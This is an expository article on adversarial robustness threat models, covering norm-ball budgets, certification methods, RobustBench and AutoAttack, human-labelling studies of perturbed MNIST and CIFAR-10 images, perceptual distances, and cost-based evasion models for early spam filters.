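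Interval bounds can be too wide because they don't record how values depend on each other. Suppose two inputs each vary between −0.1 and 0.1, and one unit computes their sum and another their difference. Both outputs lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so a unit that adds them gets an interval from −0.4 to 0.4. But that unit computes twice the first input, which can't leave the range from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the bounds for an ordinary deep network are usually too wide to prove anything. Researchers therefore train networks specifically to keep the bounds narrow, which reduces accuracy.

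The CIFAR-10 leaderboard includes one model with a provable robustness guarantee. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* trains it by combining interval bounds with tighter linear bounds. RobustBench lists its robust accuracy as 32.24% provable and 32.64% under attack. The true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, so it is known to within half a percentage point. But the model classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

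Interval bounds can also handle an L2 ball. In the first layer, the largest deviation of each unit becomes ε times the L2 norm of its weights, and later layers are handled the same way as before. An l-infinity ball is already a box, so it doesn't need this conversion. Boxes also suit decision trees, which test one feature at a time.

### Randomized smoothing and its preference for L2

Another method of certification favours L2. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing randomized smoothing, which turns any classifier into one with a guarantee. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies many noisy copies of the image, and returns the class that wins the most votes. Suppose the winner's share of the votes is p, and that p is above one half. Then the answer stays the same for every image within an L2 distance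 of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33. In practice one estimates p from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with a stated high probability.

The L2 norm appears because Gaussian noise of equal strength in every coordinate has no preferred direction. When an attacker shifts the image by δ, the overlap between the old and new clouds of noisy copies therefore depends only on ‖δ‖₂, the L2 length of δ. In the worst case, the classifier's boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift, and the winning class's share of the copies falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). This share reaches one half when ‖δ‖₂ equals R.

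For an l-infinity guarantee, the whole box has to fit inside this ball. The corners of a box with half-width ε are at an L2 distance of ε√n from its centre, so the largest box that fits has ε = R/√n. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. This gives an l-infinity budget of 2.7 levels on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. On a 299 by 299 pixel colour image, the budget is 0.29 levels, less than the smallest change an 8-bit file can record. p alone can't guarantee a larger box, because the flat boundary could be at right angles to the line from the centre to a corner.

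Certifying 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with the same p would require σ of about 0.75, meaning noise with a standard deviation of three quarters of the range from black to white. Few classifiers could recognise anything in such images. Larger images probably tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information, and this makes up for some of the loss.

### Fixed budgets and a common attack

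By 2020 researchers had published thousands of papers on adversarial examples, and many had tested their defences with weak or badly tuned attacks. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) aimed to make results comparable by testing all models in the same way. They set the l-infinity budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and at 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. They set the L2 budget for CIFAR-10 at 0.5. They took these budgets from earlier papers and explained that the budgets are meant to be small enough to leave the true label unchanged.

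The exact budget still varies slightly. Seven models on the CIFAR-10 l-infinity leaderboard are marked as using 0.031, about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) gives the L2 budget as 128/255, which is slightly above 0.5.

The two CIFAR-10 budgets each allow perturbations that the other forbids. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change one pixel value by 127 levels, but if the attacker spreads the change evenly over the image, each value can move by only 2.3 levels, compared with 8 under l-infinity. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calls the L2 setting the weaker threat and reports that robust l-infinity models averaged 7.59 points less clean accuracy than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, while robust L2 models averaged 3.50 points less.

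The common attack is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks in a row, each on the images that survived the ones before:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual training loss;
- the same attack with a loss that doesn't change when a network multiplies all its scores by a constant, a trick that can hide the gradient;
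- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label;
- Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs and no gradients.

Croce and Hein used the same settings for all datasets, models and norms, so nobody can weaken the test by tuning it badly. Talluri recounts that they re-tested more than 50 defended models and got a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points.

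AutoAttack can still miss errors. One defence had reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues then reduced it to 7.40% by restarting Square Attack 30 times. They added an automatic warning for when Square Attack, which uses no gradients, finds errors that the gradient attacks missed. They also list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found alongside AutoAttack's figure.

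The leaderboards also restrict which models may enter. A model must have useful gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. Models that break these rules often defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. But the rule against randomness also excludes randomized smoothing, so the leaderboards omit the kind of defence for which L2 has its clearest advantage.

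### Entries and scores in 2026

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) describes CIFAR-10 with l-infinity at 8/255 as the benchmark's most commonly reported task. In July 2026 Bunzel counted 186 robust models in the benchmark, 166 on l-infinity leaderboards and 20 on the L2 leaderboard.

That ratio exaggerates researchers' preference for l-infinity, because RobustBench has an L2 leaderboard only for CIFAR-10. On that dataset, it lists 98 l-infinity models and 20 L2 models. The gap has widened since 2021, when Croce and colleagues counted 63 and 18. They also named L0 and L1 as candidates for new leaderboards, but five years later the only norms Bunzel found there were l-infinity and L2.

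| Leaderboard | Budget | Models | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Year of that model | Score as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 8/255 | 98 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 2024 | April 2026 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 20 | 84.97% | 95.54% | 2023 | May 2026 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 8/255 | 38 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 2023 | April 2026 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 4/255 | 30 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 2023 | February 2026 |

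The l-infinity scores for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the RobustBench leaderboards, and the L2 score comes from the tables that Croce and colleagues publish with their software. The ImageNet score comes from a copy of those tables on the software index Ecosyste.ms. The best CIFAR-10 score under l-infinity is almost 30 points higher than Mądry and colleagues' score at the same perturbation budget. The leading model is much larger than theirs and was also trained on 300 million synthetic images.

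Bunzel gives higher figures for the best results on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack scores of 75.28% for l-infinity and 87.28% for L2. Both come from MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. An attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered the l-infinity score to 73.10%, and the current table lists the L2 score as 84.33%, so MeanSparse ranks second under both norms.

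*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% for l-infinity and 86.06% for L2 under AutoAttack. Both are above the best scores in the table, but RobustBench doesn't list its models. According to Bunzel, the newest model on any of the leaderboards dates from 2024.

### Documented reasons and conjecture

In their papers, researchers mostly justified choosing l-infinity by precedent. Mądry and colleagues pointed to earlier work. They also published their code and trained models and invited others to attack them. Croce and colleagues started with l-infinity and L2 because these were the most studied settings, and took their budgets from the literature. They also report that it became common to test new l-infinity attacks on the public models of Mądry and colleagues and one other group, because those defences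 had survived so many evaluations. Anyone who used a different norm or budget could not compare their results with these.

The l-infinity norm has computational advantages, but the claim that they drove its adoption is an inference. Mądry and colleagues mention convenience only to explain the sign step, not their choice of the l-infinity ball. Convenience could help explain why L1 has no leaderboard. It is a weaker explanation for l-infinity's lead over L2, since L2 needs only slightly more arithmetic in PGD and works better with randomized smoothing.

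The forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?* offers another explanation, which its author labels as speculation. It suggests that small-perturbation attacks are easy to work on because one short equation defines them and they require no domain knowledge. The post also summarises *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), which Goodfellow co-wrote and which reports finding no compelling real case where an attacker needs a change to be indistinguishable. If so, something other than security must explain why such attacks are popular.

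An L2 ball is as short to define as an l-infinity ball, so a short definition can't explain why l-infinity became the standard instead of L2. It could explain why norm balls in general attracted more work than realistic threat models. Consistent with this, Croce and colleagues thought their benchmark's structure should also suit areas such as malware detection, but they left those areas to other researchers because the work requires more domain expertise.

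## MNIST, where large l-infinity balls change the true digit

Norm-ball tests assume that the true label stays the same throughout the ball. For images, the true label is what people see, so several research groups checked this assumption by asking people to label images. On MNIST, they found that a large l-infinity ball around one digit contained images that people read as another digit. Models with high robust accuracy, including one with certified robustness, misclassified many of these images because they kept their original prediction.

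### Two ways for a norm to mislead

Two images that look alike can be far apart under a norm. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) compares CIFAR-10 photographs of a dog and a horse with slightly rotated or shifted copies. The copies differ from the originals in at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values, by at least 15.83 in L2 and by at least 0.87 in l-infinity. An l-infinity budget of 0.87 is about 28 times 8/255 and would let an attacker turn almost any image into almost any other.

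Two images can also be close under a norm even though they show different things. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) includes two altered versions of a photograph of a tennis ball. One looks almost unchanged and is at an L2 distance of 24.3 from the original. The other is at a distance of 23.2, and the tennis ball is gone. No L2 budget can therefore allow the harmless change to this photograph without also allowing the one that removes the ball.

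How people judge an altered image depends on the kind of change as well as its size. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) reports a user study in which a score of 50% means that people like the altered image as much as the original. Pixel noise with an average l-infinity size of 0.347 scored 33%, while large changes to colour and texture scored 44% and 41%.

### Asking people what they see

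Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people in the United States and ran a separate experiment for each of L0, L2 and l-infinity. Each participant labelled 25 images, choosing from ten categories, and saw only one kind of image:

- unaltered images;
- images altered to fool a neural network but not people;
- images altered by a similar amount to fool both.

Nobody saw an original next to its altered version. If two groups gave different labels, the images must have looked different to them.

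For L0, a member of the team edited 75 MNIST digits by hand while watching the network's predictions. For the other two norms, the researchers altered 100 CIFAR-10 images automatically. They used SSIM, a standard measure of how similar two images look, to guide the changes, raising it for one group and lowering it for the other. The networks were the public models of Mądry and colleagues.

| Norm and dataset | Size of the change | Correct on unaltered images | Correct on images altered to fool the network | Correct on images altered to fool people too |
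|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4.5% to 4.9% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 result is the clearest. The hand edits changed the digit people see by altering about 35 pixels on average. The attack by Papernot and colleagues altered a similar number, 32, but chose them to fool a network, and participants in their study could still name most of the digits.

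The CIFAR-10 results are weaker evidence about the budgets in common use, because an L2 distance of 6 is 12 times RobustBench's budget and an l-infinity distance of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues took 0.1 from Goodfellow and colleagues, who had measured it on preprocessed data rather than on pixel brightness. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller budgets might not fool people. But the 57% figure probably understates how far an L2 budget of 6 can lower accuracy. A change of 0.1 to all 3,072 values has an L2 length of only 5.54, so the L2 ball contains the entire l-infinity box, where accuracy fell to 36%.

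SSIM didn't solve the problem. The horse and its transformed copy scored only 0.36 out of 1, while a portrait and a version with another actor's face swapped in scored 0.95.

### Drawing another digit inside the box

Jacobsen and colleagues, and then Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), turned this weakness into an attack. The attack produces what they call an invariance-based adversarial example, in which the true label changes while the model's prediction stays the same, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained models to withstand perturbations within large norm balls.

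The l-infinity attack doesn't use the model at all:

1. Take a test digit and choose a different digit as the target, for example a 7 or a 4 if the original is a 1.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize the training images of the target digit by amounts that leave them readable.
3. Find the transformed image closest to the test digit.
4. Move every pixel of the test digit towards that image, by at most ε.

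The researchers made 100 such images at a budget of 0.3 and another 100 at 0.4. One researcher also altered 50 test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the images, mixed with unaltered digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit.

| Images | Share that people relabelled | Undefended network agrees with people | Network trained with PGD at 0.3 agrees | Network that rounds pixels to black or white agrees |
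|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, automatic | 21% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3, by hand | 26% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| 0.4, automatic | 37% | 51% | 16% | 8% |
| 0.4, by hand | 88% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The last three columns cover only the relabelled images. The PGD network's robust accuracy at 0.3, measured the usual way, is 92%, yet it misread every image that had become a different digit within that budget. The 0.4 images exceed the budget it trained on, so its score of 16% on them isn't evidence against its training.

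Goodfellow and colleagues argued for a limit of 0.25 because a reader can still tell blank pixels from inked ones. At 0.4, that is not enough to keep the digit from changing. An attacker can draw a new stroke at a brightness of 0.4 on a black background, fade an old stroke from 1 to 0.6, and raise the blank pixels beside it to 0.4. Every pixel stays on its original side of 0.5, but people recognize strokes by their contrast with the surrounding pixels. A network that rounds each pixel at 0.5 ignores these changes. Jacobsen and colleagues show a 1 and a 4 that become the same image after rounding.

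In Goodfellow's comparison of digits, the closest 4 and 9 he found are 0.76 apart in l-infinity. The image halfway between them is 0.38 from each, so no model can be robust at 0.4 around both digits, because it would have to classify this image as both a 4 and a 9.

### A certificate for the wrong label

The certified network came from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, whose training method also produced the certified entry on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. Its certificate proves an accuracy of at least 87% on MNIST at a budget of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tested it on all 100 of their automatically altered images at that budget. Its predictions matched the original labels on 96% of them, but matched human labels on only 63% (their introduction gives 60%). On the 50 images altered by hand, its predictions matched human labels on 12%, close to the 10%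 expected from random guessing.

The proof is correct, but it shows only that the model's prediction stays the same within the l-infinity ball. For that prediction to be right throughout the ball, the true label must stay the same too, and at a radius of 0.4 it often doesn't.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that this is a problem with budgets in general. For an image x, let ε* be the distance to the nearest image with a different true label. Under an imperfect norm, some images with x's label are further away than ε*. If the budget is at most ε*, training doesn't cover those images, and the model may wrongly change its answer on them. If the budget is larger than ε*, training teaches the model to give x's label to an image with a different true label, so no single budget prevents both errors.

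They also prove that no simple distance avoids this problem. If a distance always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, one could keep a single example of each digit and label any new image by its nearest example without error. Building such a distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier. But this condition is very strict, because it requires every 4 to be closer to every other 4 than to any 9. A distance used only for small edits to one image could fall far short of this condition and still be useful at a small budget.

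Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with PGD at budgets from 0 to 0.4 to test whether robustness training itself makes models too insensitive. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed less often with people on relabelled images, and even those trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network. Training at 0.2 gave almost no protection against ordinary attacks at 0.3, where robust accuracy was 6%, but it made the network more likely to miss a change of digit at 0.3 and above.

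Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the damage because MNIST digits are so uniform. For example, an image with many bright pixels is quite likely to be an 8. This cue remains useful after an l-infinity change of 0.4, so a network can rely on it and score well on both clean and attacked test images, although brightness isn't what makes a digit an 8. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made such shortcuts less useful, and the networks agreed with people more often. Networks trained against large l-infinity changes still did worse than an undefended network.

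The samples are small. The comparison at 0.3 uses about 21 images, and the undefended network in the 2019 paper also got all of them wrong, so the evidence that robust training made things worse at that budget is weak. The 2019 paper's text reports only 14 relabelled images at 0.3, although its table gives 21%. The higher figure may include every image for which the most common answer was a new digit, even if fewer than 70% of people gave it. These details don't affect the finding that 0.4 is too large, since people relabelled 88% of the hand-altered images.

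For photographs, the known label changes occur at budgets above the standard ones. Tramèr and colleagues cite a change of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and changes of 32/255 that turn one CIFAR-10 class into another. These cases suggest that the standard budgets can't be raised much before some labels change, though they don't show that people would relabel images at the standard budgets.

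### Training against several norms at once

When one norm allows too few harmless changes, training against several may not solve the problem. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that robustness to several at once can be impossible even in a very simple task. The class is +1 or −1, and one strong feature usually equals it. Many weak features are each slightly correlated with the class. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, each with a mean of 0.03 times the class and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum then has a mean of 300 times the class and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign almost always matches the class.

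An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift the sum by 600, which reverses it, but hardly affects the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature, but can shift the sum by at most 2. A classifier must therefore rely on the strong feature to resist the l-infinity attack and on the weak features to resist the L1 attack. Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, so no classifier does better than one that always gives the same answer.

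The trade-off is less extreme on real images. On CIFAR-10, they trained one network against l-infinity changes of 4/255 and another against L1 changes of 7.84. Each network did better than the other under the norm it was trained on, with robust accuracies of 71.0% and 66.2%, respectively. But when the attacker could choose either norm for each image, the l-infinity network classified only 16.4% of images correctly. A third network, trained on whichever attack raised the loss more, reached 61.1%. Without any trade-off it could have reached 66.2%, so training against both norms lowered robust accuracy by about five percentage points.

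On MNIST, a network trained against L1, L2 and l-infinity attacks together correctly classified only about half of the images under all three. This was partly because the l-infinity training made the network's first layer output zero for any pixel darker than the budget of 0.3, so an l-infinity attack could not affect most blank pixels. L1 and L2 attacks may push a few pixels past 0.3, but the gradient is zero until a pixel crosses that threshold, so PGD doesn't find these changes. Attacks that don't use gradients found them. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) suggests that restarting the attacks from random points might lower the reported accuracies further, although Tramèr and Boneh describe using 20 to 40 restarts for their gradient attacks.

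Attackers can also combine changes. A network trained against both l-infinity noise and small rotations and shifts classified 65.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when the attacker had to pick one kind of change. When the attacker could combine a smaller amount of each, accuracy fell to 56.0%. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%.

Progress since 2019 has been slow. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, add a penalty on correlated weights to an existing multi-norm method and test a small network on CIFAR-10. With budgets of 8/255 in l-infinity, 1.5 in L2 and 12 in L1, the network classified 37.5% of images correctly under all three attacks, compared with 35.6% for Tramèr and Boneh's approach. Training the same type of network against l-infinity alone gave 83.65% accuracy on clean images and 48.3% under l-infinity attack, about nine and five points higher than the multi-norm version's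 74.9% and 43.4%. Smaller budgets make the task much easier. With 2/255 in l-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1, accuracy was 59.9% under all three attacks and 87.1% on clean images.

Other recent gains are similar in size. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which sends each image to one or more specialised sub-networks, raises accuracy against all three norms from 15.86% to 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and from 37.52% to 39.65% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. *RAMP* (2024) reported 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on the full ImageNet with larger models. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) adds 18 kinds of attack that alter an image's content or appearance instead of staying within a norm ball. Giving the norm attacks more weight in training, and the others less, improved robustness to the norm attacks but hardly changed overall robust accuracy.

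Certificates for one norm don't carry over to another. In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) compare CIFAR-10 models at radii of 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in L2. They could certify the model trained for l-infinity on only 6.0% of images under L2, and they couldn't certify the model trained for L2 on any images under l-infinity.

### A learned perceptual distance

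Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replace the norm with LPIPS, a distance from earlier work on image similarity that is computed with a neural network. One feeds both images into an image classifier and records the activations in each layer, which respond to edges, textures and shapes. One then rescales the activations so that no layer dominates because of its size, and takes the L2 distance between the two images' activations. A slight rotation changes most pixels but changes these activations much less.

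To check LPIPS distance against human vision, the researchers showed people pairs of ImageNet-100 images, each for one second with a short blank screen in between, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on seven kinds of attack at three strengths. The more often people noticed a type of change, the larger its average LPIPS distance, with a correlation of 0.94 when AlexNet computed the distance. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) had found in a behavioural experiment that neither pixel norms nor SSIM nor distances between network activations matched the point at which people just notice a difference. The two findings are compatible because the 0.94 correlation is between averages over whole groups of images, which can correlate strongly even when the distance is wrong about many individual pairs.

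LPIPS makes attacks harder to compute because an image can't be clipped back into an LPIPS ball as it can into a box. So Laidlaw and colleagues designed a Lagrangian attack, which raises the classifier's loss but subtracts a penalty when the distance exceeds the budget. They trained networks on a faster version of this attack and tested them against five attacks not used in training: l-infinity, L2, spatial distortion, recolouring and changes to JPEG compression.

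| Training on ImageNet-100 | Clean | l-infinity | Spatial distortion | All five attacks | Lagrangian attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 22.8% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| LPIPS | 72.6% | 45.0% | 51.3% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

A network trained with LPIPS was more than two and a half times as accurate against all five attacks as one trained with L2. But its clean accuracy was 72.6%, against 89.1% for an ordinary network, and it was less robust to l-infinity attacks than a network trained on them. On CIFAR-10, the best LPIPS version resisted four unseen attacks on 27.8% of images, while a network trained directly on those four resisted them on 21.4%. The word "unseen" slightly overstates how new these attacks were to the LPIPS network. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the Lagrangian attack also fools a network on nearly every image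 vulnerable to L2 or spatial attacks, so training on the perceptual ball covers much of what those attacks can do.

The last column shows that the models remain easy to break. The Lagrangian attack stays within the LPIPS budget and leaves only 2.4% accuracy on ImageNet-100 and at most 9.8% on CIFAR-10. LPIPS gives a broader threat model, but no network trained in these experiments came close to withstanding it.

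LPIPS may also be open to attack, since it relies on a neural network. Goodfellow and colleagues had called adversarial examples disappointing because they undermine the use of network features to measure perceptual distance. An attacker might look for an obvious change that barely alters AlexNet's features. The human study offers some reassurance because it included images from the Lagrangian attack, but that attack searches for classifier errors, not for the most visible change within the budget. Sharif and colleagues searched for visible changes when they tested the norms, but these studies have not tested LPIPS in the same way.

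### Security problem or toy problem

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Justin Gilmer, Goodfellow and colleagues argue more broadly that norm-ball attacks match few real security problems, whatever the norm, because real attackers rarely have to start from a given image and keep their changes small. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. On this view, even a distance that matched human vision perfectly would not describe the constraints most attackers face.

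Defenders of norm balls mostly accept this but argue that research needs a precise problem to start from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) acknowledges that neither l-infinity nor L2 perfectly models human perception, but says both are useful because they make the threat model mathematically explicit. Jacobsen and colleagues still call norm robustness "a useful benchmark task", even though their attack exposes its faults. Their work is a good argument for precision, because without an exact l-infinity bound of 0.4, nobody could have found an image that satisfied the certificate but showed a different digit.

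The toy problem's precision doesn't guarantee that success on it carries over to harder problems. Jiang and colleagues think such success does carry over, and call norm robustness the bedrock of robustness to other changes. They report that training for several norms also helped them certify models against patches and geometric changes not used in training. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that pursuing robustness within norm balls may be a futile way to resist arbitrary adversarial examples. The CIFAR-10 results of Laidlaw and colleagues partly support both views. Training on l-infinity raised accuracy under recolouring from 0.4% to 54.5%, but under spatial distortion only from 0.0% to 4.8%.

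## Spam filters and the attacker's cost of changing a feature

The norm-ball model doesn't suit spam, because spammers write the email themselves and nobody compares it with an original. They limit their changes only because a heavily disguised advertisement sells less. Researchers who studied spam filters in 2004 and 2005 therefore measured each change by its cost to the spammer. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the study of attacks on machine learning to this work and reject the common belief that it began with deep networks in 2014. The first cost model is a decade older than the l-infinity ball of Goodfellow and colleagues.

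The filters of the time were mostly linear. Each word raised or lowered an email's spam score, and the filter blocked emails that scored above a threshold. Spammers misspelled words typical of spam and added words typical of legitimate email.

### A game with prices

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004) describes spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Changing feature i from xᵢ to v costs the spammer Wᵢ(xᵢ, v), and the cost of altering an email is the sum of these costs over its features. The spammer gains a fixed utility, ΔU, from getting a spam email past the filter. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost version that passes and sends it only if it costs less than ΔU. Otherwise the spammer sends the original, which the filter blocks.

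ΔU therefore acts as the budget. Unlike RobustBench's budget of 8/255, it has a meaning outside the model because it is what a delivered email is worth to the spammer.

To work out the filter's best response, Dalvi and colleagues require that only making no change has zero cost and that the triangle inequality holds, but they don't require symmetry. They argue that the triangle inequality holds in most real domains because an attacker can always go through an intermediate value. In the earlier bank example, where two income rises of 8,000 cost less than one of 16,000, the cost of the larger rise would be set to the total cost of the two smaller ones.

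Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Dalvi and colleagues could find one efficiently when every change either costs one unit or is impossible, but they expected the general problem to be intractable. They mainly studied one move by each side, in which the spammer attacks an ordinary filter and the filter then adapts to that attack.

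### The cheapest evasion as a knapsack problem

Their filter was naive Bayes, which treats words as independent within each class. Each feature contributes the logarithm of how much more common its value is in spam than in legitimate email, and the filter adds up these contributions. Let g be the amount by which an email's score exceeds the threshold, and dᵢᵥ the fall in the score when feature i changes to v. The variable zᵢᵥ is 1 if the spammer makes that change and 0 otherwise. The cheapest evasion solves an integer linear program:

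minimise Σ Wᵢ(xᵢ, v) · zᵢᵥ

subject to Σ dᵢᵥ · zᵢᵥ ≥ g, with at most one new value v for each feature i

Suppose three word changes cost 1, 2 and 5 and lower the spam score by 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 respectively, and the score must fall by 2 to get past the filter. The spammer can do this with the first two changes at a total cost of 3, or with the third alone at a cost of 5. The cheaper option costs 3, so the spammer attacks if getting through is worth 4 but not if it is worth 2.

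With thousands of words, trying every combination is impossible. The problem is NP-hard because it contains the 0-1 knapsack problem, in which one chooses whole items to pack the most value into a bag of limited capacity. No known algorithm solves every such problem quickly. Dalvi and colleagues instead round the scores to multiples of a small step and use dynamic programming, which builds the answer from smaller versions of the same problem. For the three words, with steps of 0.5, the lowest costs are:

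| Changes available | Fall of 0.5 | Fall of 1 | Fall of 1.5 | Fall of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| First and second | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| All three | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Each entry can be computed from the row above alone. To get a fall of 2 using the first two changes, the attacker makes the second change at a cost of 2, which leaves a fall of 0.5. The first row shows that this remaining fall costs 1. The running time grows at most in proportion to the number of steps in g times the number of possible feature values. Smaller steps take longer but can bring the answer as close to the exact one as desired.

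We can rule out many attacks at once without filling in the table. The best of the three changes lowers the score by 0.75 per unit of cost, so a spammer with a budget of 2 can lower it by at most 1.5. If g is 2, no attack within that budget succeeds.

The lowest-cost evasion in this example only just reaches the threshold. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed, and argue that a security test should assume an attacker who uses the whole budget to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer. In Dalvi and colleagues' game, the spammer knows the filter exactly, so a margin would add cost without any benefit. A real spammer who is unsure of the threshold might well prefer the third word, which costs 5 and leaves a margin of 0.5.

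### Three price lists for the same spam

Dalvi and colleagues tested the model on two email collections. One of them, Ling-Spam, has 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails. They set the utility of a delivered spam email at 20 and tried three sets of rules:

- The spammer can only add words, at a cost of 1 each, so about 20 additions are affordable.
- The spammer can only add words, at a cost of 0.1 per character, which allows about 200 characters.
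- The spammer can only replace words with synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, at a cost of 1 each.

The adapted filter estimates how likely it is that a spammer produced an email by disguising another spam email. The table shows how many of the 481 spam emails got through when the filter treated blocking a legitimate email as ten times as bad as missing a spam email.

| Attack | Missed by ordinary filter | Missed by adapted filter |
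|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Added words, priced per word | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, priced per character | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

In this experiment, the two ways of assigning costs to added words gave nearly the same result. Limiting which changes the spammer could make, by allowing only synonyms, had a larger effect, probably because many words have few synonyms.

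The adapted filter also blocked fewer legitimate emails. It blocked none when the attack added words and one when the attack used synonyms, while the ordinary filter blocked two. A spammer who can easily disguise an email would not send it undisguised, so a suspicious email without a disguise is more likely to be legitimate.

These results favour the filter because it knew the spammer's costs and utility exactly, while the spammer didn't know that the filter had adapted. When both sides kept adapting in the added-words game, they never settled. The filter learned to treat the added words as signs of spam, the spammer stopped using them, and the words then looked harmless again. The filter's average utility alternated between two levels.

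### Why one feature is enough

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. They also used a simpler cost, a weighted L1 distance from the email xᵃ that the spammer would most like to send:

a(x) = a₁|x₁ − x₁ᵃ| + a₂|x₂ − x₂ᵃ| + … + aₙ|xₙ − xₙᵃ|

Each aᵢ is positive and gives the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name from an advertisement, for example, should cost more than removing most other words. Unlike Dalvi and colleagues' costs, these are symmetric, and doubling a change doubles its cost.

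If the features are continuous and the filter is linear with weights wᵢ, the lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the highest ratio |wᵢ|/aᵢ. Call this ratio r. Each unit of cost lowers the score by at most r, whichever feature the attacker changes, so lowering it by g costs at least g/r. Changing only the feature with the highest ratio costs exactly g/r.

An l-infinity attacker does the opposite and, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear derivation, moves every feature whose weight isn't zero. Take the earlier weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, and let the costs per unit be 4, 1 and 1. The ratios are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. To lower the score by 0.35, the two attackers would choose these changes:

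| What the attacker minimises | Change | Weighted L1 cost | l-infinity size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted L1 cost | (0, 0.35, 0) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| l-infinity size | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The first feature has the largest weight, but its cost is too high for it to be the best choice. If all three costs were equal, the attacker would change only that feature.

The one-feature result assumes that a feature can move as far as necessary. If the feature reaches a limit, the attacker also has to change the one with the next-highest ratio. Features that record only whether a word is present can move by at most one unit, so the attacker again has to solve a knapsack problem.

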